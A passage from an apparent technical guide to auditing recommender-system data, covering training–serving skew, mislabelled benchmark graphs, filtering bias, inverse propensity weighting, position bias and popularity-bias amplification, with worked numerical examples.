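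The auditor then counts each feature's missing values separately for each country, app version and type of item. A low rate can be misleading because old values can hide gaps. DoorDash, a food delivery company, found that most of the feature values behind its predictions were two to three days old, although its training data assumed a delay of one day. It attributed values more than four days old to old data left in its feature store, which made fewer values appear to be missing. Default values can also hide gaps. For example, if software replaces a missing star rating with 0, a new app looks like a badly rated one. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, which describes a data-checking tool from Amazon, warns that poorly chosen defaults can change predictions unexpectedly. The auditor should count defaults as missing and record how old each value is.

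Next comes a comparison of the training and serving distributions. For a feature with a few possible values, a convenient distance is the largest difference in the share of any one value:

distance = the maximum, over all values, of |share in training − share in serving|.

Here is an invented comparison of a "user's language" feature in 100,000 training rows and 100,000 serving requests from the same day.

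| Value | Training | Serving | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.0% | 50.2% | 0.2 |
| Spanish | 25.1% | 24.9% | 0.2 |
| Portuguese | 15.0% | 5.1% | 9.9 |
| Missing | 9.9% | 19.8% | 9.9 |

The distance is 9.9 points. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely move a share by more than 0.7 points, so something is wrong. Both tables would have passed a schema check that required a language in 75% of rows. About two thirds of the Portuguese speakers have no language value at serving time, so the live system gives them the recommendations the model learned for people whose language is unknown.

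This distance also identifies the values to investigate. Baylor and colleagues warn that more abstract measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which summarises the difference between two distributions in one number, produce alerts that are hard to understand and act on. Their users tended to switch off checks that produced confusing alerts or too many false ones. The auditor should therefore choose a threshold that ordinary daily variation seldom crosses.

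An auditor can locate the cause by replaying logged requests. They run the raw inputs from, say, 10,000 requests through the training code and compare every feature and the final score with what the live system logged. As Zinkevich notes, the same example should get exactly the same result in both places, so a difference probably indicates an engineering error. If every mismatch involves the language code "pt-BR", the serving software probably doesn't recognise Brazilian Portuguese. According to sysdesign-wiki, Pinterest also runs the reverse test, sending training examples through the live system.

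Logging features at serving time, as Meta does to avoid leakage, also prevents much of this skew. *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this and reports over 99% consistency between the features used in serving and training. An auditor should ask where the mismatches are, because if one of a model's 200 features were mismatched every time, overall consistency could still be 99.5%.

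A replay can't reveal a fault in the source data that both programs use. If the catalogue tags a Portuguese film as Spanish, the training and serving programs will both treat it as Spanish. To estimate how common such errors are, the auditor can compare the tags of 200 randomly chosen films with the films themselves. Ten wrong tags would suggest an error rate of 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

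### Valid files attached to the wrong items

HuggingBench, a benchmark published in 2025, shows that a dataset can pass ordinary checks and still be wrong. It tests how well recommenders suggest AI models, datasets and applications on the Hugging Face website, using about a million "likes" from 38,624 users. It also includes four *knowledge graphs*, networks of facts such as which model is a modified version of another.

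*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) found that three of the four graphs attached their facts to the wrong items. The recommenders treat item 17166 in the table of likes as number 17166 in the graph. In one graph, however, item 17166, a language model, was number 366541, so a recommender gave it the facts about an unrelated application. Every number was unique and within the permitted range, and each set of files passed 34 such checks. Matching the items by name revealed the error in seconds.

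Podstawski renumbered the graphs and retrained the three recommenders that use them, three times each. The measure was Recall@10, the share of a user's hidden likes that appear in the top ten recommendations. These are the averages for the graph that includes facts up to two links away from each item.

| Recommender | Released graph | Corrected graph |
|---|---|---|
| KGCL | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| KGRec | 9.4% | 14.8% |
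| KGIN | 12.0% | 14.5% |

The correction improved every recommender on every affected graph, by 4% to 73% in relative terms. It also reversed 10 of 27 comparisons between recommenders or between graphs. KGIN appeared better than KGRec with the released graph above, but came out slightly worse with the corrected one.

Rarely liked items gained most in relative terms. With another of the graphs, KGRec found 0.4% of the hidden likes for items with one to four likes in the training data before the correction, and 2.0% after it. For the most popular items, the figure rose only from 14.8% to 15.5%. Popular items have enough likes for a recommender to work without the graph. They also dominate the average, which made the fault harder to notice.

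Some of the bad results came from the software and training settings rather than the data. A software fault gave KGIN scores near zero in the original study, so Podstawski used the original developers' program instead. The benchmark also stopped training after 100 passes through the data, before some models had finished learning. With a limit of 500, the average gain from correcting one graph for KGRec fell from 6.1 percentage points to 3.7. An auditor who had repaired only the graph would have overestimated the damage from the wrong links.

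Podstawski also found a possible leak. The site's like counters, recorded when the data was collected, may include the likes that the benchmark hides for testing. Adding the counters to a simple recommender didn't improve its results, but they could still help other models.

The same numbering problem can arise when someone combines two versions of one dataset. Two versions of a popular Amazon book dataset are each consistent on their own, but they use the same number for the same book in only 32 of 24,915 cases.

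### Whom a filtered dataset describes

Filters can distort data even when they work as written. Zinkevich describes a Google Plus pipeline that dropped old posts because it supplied a page of fresh, popular ones. Engineers copied the pipeline for the main stream, where old posts still mattered, and the copy dropped them too.

Researchers routinely filter out users and items with few interactions. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 517 papers and found that such filters dominate data preparation. The order of the user and item filters can change which users remain. A user with five ratings passes a five-rating minimum, but fails if the item filter has already removed an obscure film the user rated. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) reports that swapping the order changed the number of remaining users in one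 Amazon dataset by about 22,000. The paper recommends repeating both filters until every user and item meets the minimum. The result, called a *k-core*, is the same whichever filter runs first.

A k-core is reproducible, but it may represent very few people. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026) required at least ten interactions per user and three per item in data from Daraz, an online shop in Bangladesh. This kept 32.8% of interactions but only 4.2% of users. The 39,550 remaining users averaged 22 interactions each, while the roughly 900,000 removed users had averaged no more than about two.

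Filtering out less active customers can change which recommender appears best. Suppose recommender A finds 30% of the hidden purchases of very active customers and 5% of everyone else's, while B finds 25% and 10%. A scores higher in a test on just the very active customers. If they are 4% of all customers, A's average over everyone is 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 5% = 6.0%, compared with 10.6% for B.

In the bachelor's thesis *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (University of Siegen, 2025), Winter tested how removing users with few interactions affects eleven algorithms on five datasets. The minimum for keeping a user ranged from 5 to 100 interactions, and in some datasets as few as 2% of users remained. Traditional algorithms scored higher when Winter both trained and tested them on the filtered data. Most of that advantage disappeared when the test included the less active users, and all the algorithms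 did worse on this fuller test as the training filter became stricter.

Filtering out users with few interactions has practical benefits. A person with one interaction can't supply both a training example and a test example, and smaller datasets take less time to process. But a company that filters its training data can still test on every user with enough interactions, and report the results separately for occasional and frequent users. For people with a single interaction, it needs another method, such as a live experiment or a survey.

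## Estimating what the data leaves out

Even a log with no lost taps or mismatched files covers only a small part of what an auditor wants to know. Most users have never seen most items, and the cases in the log differ systematically from the missing ones, which is called *selection bias*. If the auditor knows how likely the log was to record each case, fairly simple arithmetic can correct much of this bias.

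### How cases get into the log

Users choose what to rate, the system selects what to show, and people tend to click whatever is near the top. In this table, arrows mean "influences". An *impression* is a record that an item appeared on a particular user's screen.

| Process | Causal diagram | What an impression log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Opinion of a film → decision to rate it → recorded rating | Who had the chance to rate the film and didn't, but not what they thought of it |
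| Exposure | Past behaviour → system's choice of items → what the user sees → recorded click | Which items the user never saw |
| Position | Predicted interest → place in the list → attention → recorded click | The place, if the log stores it, but not how much the place mattered |

A service can record exposure by logging impressions. Self-selection is harder to detect because a user's opinion of an item affects both the rating and whether the user gives one. Chen and colleagues point out that looking only at recorded cases can create an association that doesn't exist among all cases. Suppose horror fans rate every horror film they watch and give 4 stars on average, while people who don't care for horror rate one only if they would give it 5. In the log, the second group appears to like horror more than the fans do.

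### Songs people chose and songs they were given

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compares ratings of songs that listeners chose to rate with ratings of songs picked at random. In 2006, the researchers asked 5,400 listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Every listener had already rated at least ten songs from that set by choice.

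Four and five stars were many times more common among the self-chosen ratings than in the survey. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so the survey doesn't seem to have changed people's judgements. The researchers used ratings from 400 of the listeners to estimate how likely an opinion at each star level was to appear in the log.

| Opinion of the song | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
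|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the log records it | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was therefore 16 times as likely to reach the log as a one-star opinion. Yet 78% of listeners said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 94% for songs they loved. People may misreport their habits, but exposure probably explains part of the gap between the survey and the log, because LaunchCast adapted its stations to listeners' ratings and so presumably seldom played songs they would hate. An impression log would have let the researchers separate the two causes.

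The missing opinions also made the model's predictions less accurate. When the model didn't account for how ratings got into the log, its predictions for the random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. When the researchers supplied the five probabilities in the table, the error fell to 0.71. Most of this gain disappeared when they then let the model adjust the probabilities, apparently because it treated almost all missing ratings as two-star opinions. A log contains little information about its own gaps, so even a few hundred people's ratings of random songs can be very valuable.

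### Inverse propensity weighting

The *propensity* of a case is the probability that the log records it. If only one in twenty people with a certain opinion leaves a rating, each of those ratings can stand for twenty people. *Inverse propensity weighting* applies this idea to every recorded outcome:

estimated average = (sum of outcome ÷ propensity over the recorded cases) ÷ (number of all cases, recorded or not).

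A case with outcome Y and propensity p appears in the log with probability p. If it appears, it adds Y/p to the sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore p × (Y/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = Y, the same as if the log were complete. This holds for every case, which is why the estimate is right on average.

Suppose 1,000 people have an opinion of a film. Of these, 100 are fans who would rate it 5, and the other 900 would rate it 2, so the true mean is 2.3. Each fan leaves a rating with probability 0.8, and each of the others does so with probability 0.05.

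| Group | People | Rating | Propensity | Expected ratings in the log | Each rating stands for | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.25 people | 500 |
| Others | 900 | 2 | 0.05 | 45 | 20 people | 1,800 |

The plain average of the 125 recorded ratings is (400 + 90) / 125 = 3.92. Weighting them gives (500 + 1,800) / 1,000 = 2.3, the true mean.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought this method to rating prediction. It compares showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases researchers learn the outcome only for those who received the treatment. Engineers can also use the weights in training, dividing each rating's error by its propensity so that the kinds of rating people seldom leave count for more.

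Ignoring the weights can make a bad recommender look better than a good one. Schnabel and colleagues filled in the gaps in a MovieLens dataset so that they knew every "true" rating, then hid about 95% of the ratings, low ones more often than high ones. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, a much less serious mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the visible ratings alone gave 0.011 and 0.173, because they included few of the one-star films. Weighting the visible ratings recovered the true figures.

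### When the weights are wrong

If the auditor wrongly sets the other viewers' propensity to 0.1, each of their 45 ratings stands for 10 people instead of 20. The estimate becomes (500 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.4, which is lower than any rating given but still closer to the truth than the uncorrected average of 3.92. With a propensity of 0.02, the estimate would be 5.0, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected average.

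Schnabel and colleagues show that each case falls short by its outcome × (1 − true propensity ÷ assumed propensity). For each of the 900 others, that is 2 × (1 − 0.05/0.1) = 1, which lowers the average over 1,000 people by 0.9.

The auditor can sometimes catch such a mistake by adding up the weights. The sum should be roughly the number of all cases, here 1,000, but with the wrong propensity it is 100 + 450 = 550. Two mistakes in opposite directions could still leave the sum close to 1,000. A variant called *self-normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights and gives 1,400 / 550 = 2.55, much closer to 2.3.

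A propensity of zero is worse than a wrong one because no choice of weights can correct for it. If the others never rated the film, the log would contain only fives and none of their ratings to weight. Ordinary weighting would give an estimate of 0.5, and the self-normalised version would give 5. Zero propensities are common in recommenders. If a system always shows only the ten highest-scoring videos, the eleventh has no chance of being shown, however many years of logs the system collects.

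Very small propensities also make the estimate vary more by chance. With the correct value of 0.05, the others would give about 45 ratings, but chance would typically shift that number by six or seven, and the estimate by about 0.26 either way. If their propensity were 0.005, only four or five of them would rate the film on average, and each would stand for 200 people. Three ratings would then give an estimate of 1.7, and six would give 2.9.

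Engineers often limit this noise by *clipping*, or raising every propensity below some minimum to that minimum. A minimum of 0.1 would halve the noise in the original film example but also produce the wrong answer of 1.4. An auditor should therefore ask what minimum a company uses and how the result changes without it.

### Where the propensities come from

When software chooses items at random with known probabilities, engineers can simply log the probabilities. When users do the choosing, somebody has to estimate them, and a small random sample makes this much easier. In the film example, 36% of recorded ratings are twos and 12.5% of people left a rating. If a random survey finds that 90% of people would give the film a 2, then

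propensity of a 2 = 0.36 × 0.125 / 0.90 = 0.05.

Schnabel and colleagues used this method on data from the Yahoo song survey. They set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate propensities and tested on the rest. Weighting cut the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, so the typical error fell from about 1.4 stars to 1.0.

Their second dataset came from 290 online workers who browsed a simulated shop, rated 24 coats they had looked at, and then rated 16 random ones. The researchers estimated propensities without a random sample, using facts such as a shopper's age and a coat's colour. The error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. This method assumes that no hidden factor, including the shopper's opinion of the coat, affects which coats get a rating. That assumption may explain the smaller gain, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because shoppers who had to rate 24 coats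 also had less freedom than radio listeners to rate only their favourites.

### How much position matters

Clicks need a correction for position as well. The *position-based model* assumes that

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at that position × chance that the item appeals to the user.

If the first factor is known, it can serve as the propensity. But it is hard to estimate from clicks, because a good recommender puts the best items first, so top items would get more clicks even if users read every list to the end. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs, the chance that a worker marked a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. The experiment did not randomise the order within lists, so the paper warns against reading the fall as an effect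 of position.

Shuffling a list of recommendations separates the effect of an article's position on clicks from the effect of its relevance. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) analysed 10 million article recommendations on Sowiport, a digital library, and in JabRef, a program for managing references. Each list had six articles, and software shuffled about half of the lists. Across the shuffled lists, every slot gets equally relevant articles on average, so any difference in clicks between slots comes from their position.

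| Service | Clicks per recommendation, all slots | Top slot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowiport | 0.123% | 0.189% | 53% more |
| JabRef | 0.683% | 1.276% | 87% more |

A correction based on these figures would count a click on JabRef's top slot as about half an average click. Relevance still affected clicks, since a slot on Sowiport got 29% more of them when it happened to hold the most relevant article.

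Eye-tracking studies suggest that the position-based model is too simple. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023), a review, mentions one in which users clicked the first result substantially more often than the second, although they looked at both about equally often. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, reports a similar problem with *carousels*, the swipeable rows of pictures that Netflix uses. When 87 people chose films from screens with ten rows in random order, the chance of a click depended on the row, even among films they had looked at. Weights that correct only for whether someone looked would leave this effect in the data.

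Whether someone clicks on a film also depends on the alternatives. Kang is developing a model in which each film has an appeal score u, and its chance of a click is e^u divided by the sum of e^u over all the films the person considers. A film with a score of 1 shown with a film with a score of 0 gets 73% of the clicks. Adding another film with a score of 1 lowers the first film's share to 42%, although its appeal hasn't changed. An auditor therefore needs to know what else was on the screen.

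Other work on carousels points to the need for better logs. De Leon-Martinez (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, concludes that models using clicks alone are fundamentally limited. *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth* (2026) describes a fairly easy improvement, which is to record how far each user browsed. Items beyond that point are then left out of the calculation instead of being counted as rejections.

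### Data with random or complete exposure

A few companies have published data that avoids some of these gaps. For *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) worked with the video app Kuaishou. Each time the app prepared a list for a selected user, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one of the videos with a random one from a pool of 7,583. In about two weeks, the app showed random videos 1,186,059 times to 27,285 people, an average of 43 times each, without telling them which videos were random. Every video in the pool had the same chance of appearing, so researchers don't have to estimate the propensities of the random videos.

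Random exposure doesn't make the data representative of all videos or users. The ordinary recommendations in the same dataset cover 32 million videos, nearly all of which had no chance of entering the random pool. The researchers also began with over 200,000 users and dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos. Those who remained probably use the app more than most users do.

*KuaiRec*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), instead fills in nearly the whole table, recording how 1,411 Kuaishou users responded to almost all of 3,327 videos. The researchers first looked for users and videos with few gaps between them, a selection they acknowledge favours popular videos. They then had the app show those users the videos they had missed. The last 0.4% of entries are missing because some users had blocked certain authors.

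They then hid parts of the table to imitate exposure bias and tested eight recommenders on the rest. A trivial program that always recommended the most widely liked videos did well when the visible part consisted mainly of those videos, and worse as more of the table became visible. Filling the gaps with a model's estimates only partly corrected the comparison.

### Do the corrections hold up in practice?

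*Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) tested recommenders on the randomly shown videos in the KuaiRand dataset. Models with any of three existing corrections, including inverse propensity weighting, did better than models without a correction.

A large test on web search was much less favourable. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used logs from Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and expert judgements of about 7,000 searches. Several methods estimated a strong effect of position on clicks, and correcting for it improved click predictions. But it didn't consistently improve the ranking by the experts' standards, and weighting sometimes made the ranking worse.

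The researchers also trained language models from scratch on the clicks and scored them by DCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. A random order scored about 6.7.

| Training method | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Hager and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Users may behave in more complex ways than the position-based model assumes, as the eye-tracking results suggest. The experts also judged many documents that ranked too low to appear in the click logs, and they may disagree with users about what is relevant. In that case, clicks would be a poor proxy for the experts' judgements even if the weights were right. Because search differs from recommendation, these results are a reason for caution about the method, but they don't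 measure how it performs in a video feed.

In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) examined how badly an ordinary log can mislead someone choosing a recommender. They ranked about a hundred versions of common recommenders on ordinary data, and again on much more complete data from the same service. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

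For MovieLens, the complete data came from 51 users who judged a large pool of films. When the goal was a short list of films that users very much wanted to see, the best test design reached a τ of 0.29, which means it put about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance. For KuaiRec, τ was negative in every comparison, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59, and in the worst case only about a fifth of the pairs were in the right order.

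None of the adjustments they tried solved the problem. One of them tests a recommender on a sample in which popular items appear more often. On MovieLens, this raised τ from 0.26 to 0.29 for short lists but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18 for long ones. They did not test propensity weighting, so their results show how serious the problem is but leave open whether weighting would solve it. The reversal on KuaiRec may also have other causes. For example, the researchers couldn't split that data by time, and some of the models treated watch times as ratings.

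The studies support weighting most strongly where researchers had random data both to set the propensities and to check the result. If a company says it has "debiased" its logs but has no random data to test this on, an auditor should treat the claim as unproven.

### What to request, and what it costs users

An auditor should ask the company for four things:

- *Impressions*: one row for every item that reached a user's screen, including those the user ignored, with the time and the other items on the screen.
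- *Positions*: the item's place on the page, and how far the user scrolled or swiped.
- *Scores and probabilities*: the ranking system's score for each item and, if the system chooses partly at random, the item's chance of appearing.
- *A slice of randomised traffic*: a small share of recommendations that software picks at random, with the size of the share, the pool of items and every exclusion.

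The first three require more storage and raise privacy questions, but they don't change what anyone sees. Companies may also already have some useful variation in rank, since testing two ranking systems at once can put the same document in different positions. Hager and colleagues used documents that had appeared at different ranks to estimate the effect of position. They caution that the differences in rank on Baidu were probably not random, so this method is a weaker substitute for shuffling.

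How much randomised traffic affects users depends on what the software randomises. Shuffling the six articles on Sowiport and JabRef made no meaningful difference to the average click rate. Docear, another recommender of research papers, drew ten papers at random from its 50 best matches. According to *Apache Lucene as Content-Based-Filtering Recommender System* (2017), their click rate was 4.73%, about 15% lower than the 5.55% for papers from the top ten. Articles that Collins and colleagues drew from the entire collection did far worse.

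| What the software randomises | What an auditor can learn | Cost in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the chosen items | The effect of position | Almost none on Sowiport and JabRef |
| The choice among the best 50 | The appeal of items just below the cut-off | About 15% on Docear |
| The choice among all items | The appeal of items the system would never show | About 91% on Sowiport |

These losses apply only to the randomised recommendations. If Sowiport gave 1% of its slots to completely random articles, it would lose about 0.9% of its clicks. If a service that makes a million recommendations a day did the same, it would have 10,000 random ones a day, enough to measure a 2% click rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. An auditor who wants separate figures for small groups would have to collect data for longer.

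In return, the slice lets an auditor answer questions that ordinary logs can't, however much data they hold. If the job site from the first section showed a random selection of engineering posts to equally qualified women and men, the auditor could see whether women apply less often when they have the same opportunities. On the music service from the same section, random plays would show women artists' share of plays under equal exposure, which is missing from the log.

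Clicks don't measure all the harm that random recommendations can do. A dull video wastes a few seconds, but a jobseeker who sees irrelevant vacancies may miss a deadline, and a random video about dieting could harm someone with an eating disorder. The company should therefore draw from a pool of safe and plausible items, such as vacancies in the right city, and tell users that it runs such tests, which Kuaishou apparently did not do. It must also document which items it excluded from the pool, because those items have a propensity of zero and the slice provides no evidence about them.

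## Measuring how popularity in the data grows in the recommendations

In most logs, a few items account for most of the interactions. A recommender that recommended each item in proportion to its share of the interactions would reproduce this skew. Many recommenders favour popular items even more strongly, and retraining on the resulting interactions can increase the skew further.

### Shares, the Gini index and popularity lift

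Suppose a music service has four songs and a log of 100 plays. Its recommender fills 100 slots, where a slot is one place in a listener's list of recommendations.

| Song | Plays in the log | Recommendation slots |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 |

The most direct measure compares an item's share of the data with its share of the recommendations. For example, song A has 70% of the plays and 90% of the recommendation slots. In a large catalogue, the auditor compares groups of items and has to decide which items count as popular. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, found papers that drew the line at the top 20%, 10% or 1% of items, and they warn that the choice can change the results substantially.

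Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained a matrix factorisation model on data from Douban, a Chinese review website. The most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions and got over 99.7% of the recommendation slots. Their share grew modestly in relative terms, but the other 80% of items lost about 98% of theirs, going from 13.7% of the interactions to under 0.3% of the slots. The most popular 0.6% of items filled more than 63% of the slots.

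The *Gini index* summarises inequality across the whole catalogue without a dividing line. It is 0 if all items have equal counts and approaches 1 if one item has everything:

Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs of items, counting each pair twice) ÷ (2 × number of items² × average count).

For the plays, the six differences add up to 210, so the index is 420 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.525. For the slots, it is 560 / 800 = 0.70. If an analyst left out songs C and D because they never appeared in the recommendations, the index for the slots would fall to 0.40, and the recommender would seem to have reduced inequality. The index also doesn't depend on which songs have the most slots, so it would still be 0.70 if song D had 90 slots and song A had none.

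*Popularity lift* takes account of which items the system recommends by comparing their average popularity with that of the items people already use. If a song's popularity is its number of plays, the average across all plays in the log is 0.70 × 70 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.10 × 5 = 53.5. The average across the recommendation slots is 0.90 × 70 + 0.10 × 20 = 65, so the lift is about 21%. An auditor can also calculate the lift for each listener. For someone who plays only songs C and D, recommendations with an average popularity of 65 are 13 times as popular as the songs that person chose. The same recommendations are slightly less popular than the choices of someone who plays only song A.

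All three measures give every position in a list equal weight. Mansoury (2021) defines exposure the same way in *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, so an item recommended to 2 of 100 users has an exposure of 2% wherever it appears in their lists. If popular items also occupy the best positions, these measures understate their advantage.

### When popular items deserve their places

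An item can be popular because it is better or cheaper than others, or because it appeals to more people. Popular items are also a sensible first recommendation for a new user the service has no data on, and Netflix deliberately includes some unpersonalised popularity in its video rankings. But popularity can also come from advertising, bots, outrage or the output of an earlier recommender.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues therefore define popularity bias by its effects. A system has this bias if its focus on popular items limits its value or harms some of the people involved. Under this definition, a Gini index of 0.70 does not by itself show bias. The auditor also needs evidence of lost value or harm, such as listeners who can't find the music they like. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also object to treating every reduction in the popularity of recommended items as a gain in fairness, since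 some items are unpopular only because few people like them.

Experiments with users support this caution. In one, 382 people used a simulated hotel booking site. When every hotel had rooms, a plain list of the most popular hotels satisfied users most. In high season, when the popular hotels were full, a hybrid recommender did best. In a smaller study with 44 people, a music recommender designed for novelty offered fresher artists, but the average relevance score fell from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5. But when a film streaming service spent several months testing a method that matches the popularity of recommendations to each user's habits, people watched more varied films and the click rate did not fall.

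Randomised traffic, described in the previous section, can help separate an item's appeal from its past exposure. In the four-song example, song A has 14 times as many plays as song C. If listeners who get songs at random finish A twice as often as C, A's appeal explains part of its lead but probably not all of it.

### Why models exaggerate popularity

A model's scores for every user and item form a large table. *Singular value decomposition* splits this table into layers that add up to the original. Each layer has a pattern of numbers across the items (a *singular vector*), a number for each user that shows how strongly the pattern applies to them, and an overall strength (the *singular value*), which is largest for the leading layer.

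Lin and colleagues examined the score tables of three kinds of model trained on data from MovieLens, Douban and Globo, a Brazilian news site. They compared the leading item pattern with the items' interaction counts using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity was above 0.98 in every case, so the leading layer mostly encodes how popular each item is, and individual tastes have to come from the weaker layers.

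Two ordinary features of recommenders weaken those layers further. Engineers keep embeddings short to save memory and prevent overfitting, and a model with 50 numbers per embedding can represent at most 50 layers before any final rescaling of the scores. The model also learns strong layers first. In the theory that Lin and colleagues cite, the time a layer takes to emerge is roughly inversely proportional to its final strength, so training may stop before the weak layers have grown. On MovieLens, popular items took a larger share of recommendations when the embeddings were shorter. Their share peaked early in training and then fell, but it stayed high unless training went on for very long.

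### A worked example with two items

Suppose 60 of 100 users have used only item X, 20 only item Y, and 20 both. X has 80 of the 120 interactions, or 67%. A 1 in the table means the user has used the item.

The leading pattern is the pair of numbers (a, b), with a² + b² = 1, that makes this sum as large as possible:

60 × a² + 20 × b² + 20 × (a + b)².

The pattern is (0.924, 0.383), which has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the interaction counts (80, 40). A one-dimensional model keeps only this pattern. To score an item for a user, it adds up the pattern's values for the items the user has already used, then multiplies the total by the value for the item being scored. For someone who has used only Y, the total is 0.383, so X scores 0.383 × 0.924 = 0.354 and Y scores 0.383 × 0.383 = 0.147.

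| Users | Number | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only X | 60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Used only Y | 20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Used both | 20 | 1.21 | 0.50 |

X comes first for everyone, including the 20 people who have only ever used Y. X has 67% of the interactions but gets 100% of the top slots. The example assumes that the service can recommend items people have already used, as a music service does with songs.

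A second layer corrects the mistake. For someone who has used only Y, it subtracts 0.354 from X's score and adds about 0.85 to Y's, which restores the true values of 0 and 1. But if training stops when the second layer is at only a tenth of its full strength, X scores about 0.32 and Y about 0.23, so X still comes first. The same kind of model trained on the same data can therefore copy the skew or amplify it, depending on the embedding size and the training time.

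### What the theorems guarantee

Lin and colleagues prove two theorems about this mechanism. Both assume that popularity follows a *power law*, in which the number of interactions with the g-th most popular item is proportional to 1/g^α. The larger α is, the more steeply interactions fall from the most popular item to the rest.

The first theorem gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between a model's leading item pattern and item popularity, provided the model has enough capacity. The bound approaches 1 as the skew grows. For α above 2, it is √((2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)), where ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α and so on. The bound is about 0.89 for α = 3 and 0.98 for α = 5.

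Popularity falls much less steeply from item to item in real catalogues. With α = 2, all the items together would have only about 1.6 times as many interactions as the top item. In the MovieLens data that Lin and colleagues used, the ratio is over 200 by their figures. The measured similarities are therefore better evidence about real systems than this minimum.

The second theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of users whose first recommendation is the most popular item, provided the leading pattern almost matches popularity. This minimum rises or stays the same as the leading singular value grows relative to the others. In the two-item example, the theorem correctly guarantees that X comes first for every user when the model has one layer. With both layers at full strength, the guaranteed minimum is zero, although X still comes first for at least 60% of users. The theorem therefore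 explains the direction of the effect but often can't predict its size.

### Penalising the leading layer

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

training objective = prediction error + β × (largest singular value)².

A larger β pushes the model more strongly toward a weaker popularity layer. In the two-item example with the undertrained second layer, halving this layer would give X about 0.14 and Y about 0.16 for the people who have used only Y, so they would get the right recommendation. In the one-dimensional model, the same change would halve both scores and leave X first, because the model has no other layer to represent taste.

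Calculating the largest singular value exactly would make one pass through the Douban data take over 16 hours, compared with 2.1 seconds without the penalty. Because the leading pattern is so close to popularity, Lin and colleagues could instead estimate the value from each item's total score, and a pass still took 2.1 seconds.

The accuracy measure is NDCG, which is higher when items a user actually chose are nearer the top of the list. The ordinary test uses a random sample of the log. The balanced test represents all items equally, and the random-exposure test uses the ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats described in the previous section.

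| Data and test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, ordinary | 0.357 | 0.386 |
| MovieLens, balanced | 0.149 | 0.175 |
| Douban, ordinary | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Douban, balanced | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Globo, ordinary | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| Globo, balanced | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Yahoo songs, random exposure | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| Coats, random exposure | 0.555 | 0.587 |

Across seven datasets, the penalty beat five other corrections in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the ordinary test on Globo, where the penalty did slightly worse than no correction.

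The large gains in the balanced tests partly reflect the tests' design, because any method that recommends rare items more often scores higher when those items get equal weight. The gains were only 2% and 6% in the random-exposure tests, which are better evidence that the recommendations suit people's tastes. Raising β steadily reduced the share of popular items, but accuracy first rose and then fell, so some of the information in the popularity layer was evidently useful.

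### How retraining can widen the gap

These tests cover a single round of training, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the bias develops in a feedback loop. The two-item example shows why the outcome depends on users as well as the model.

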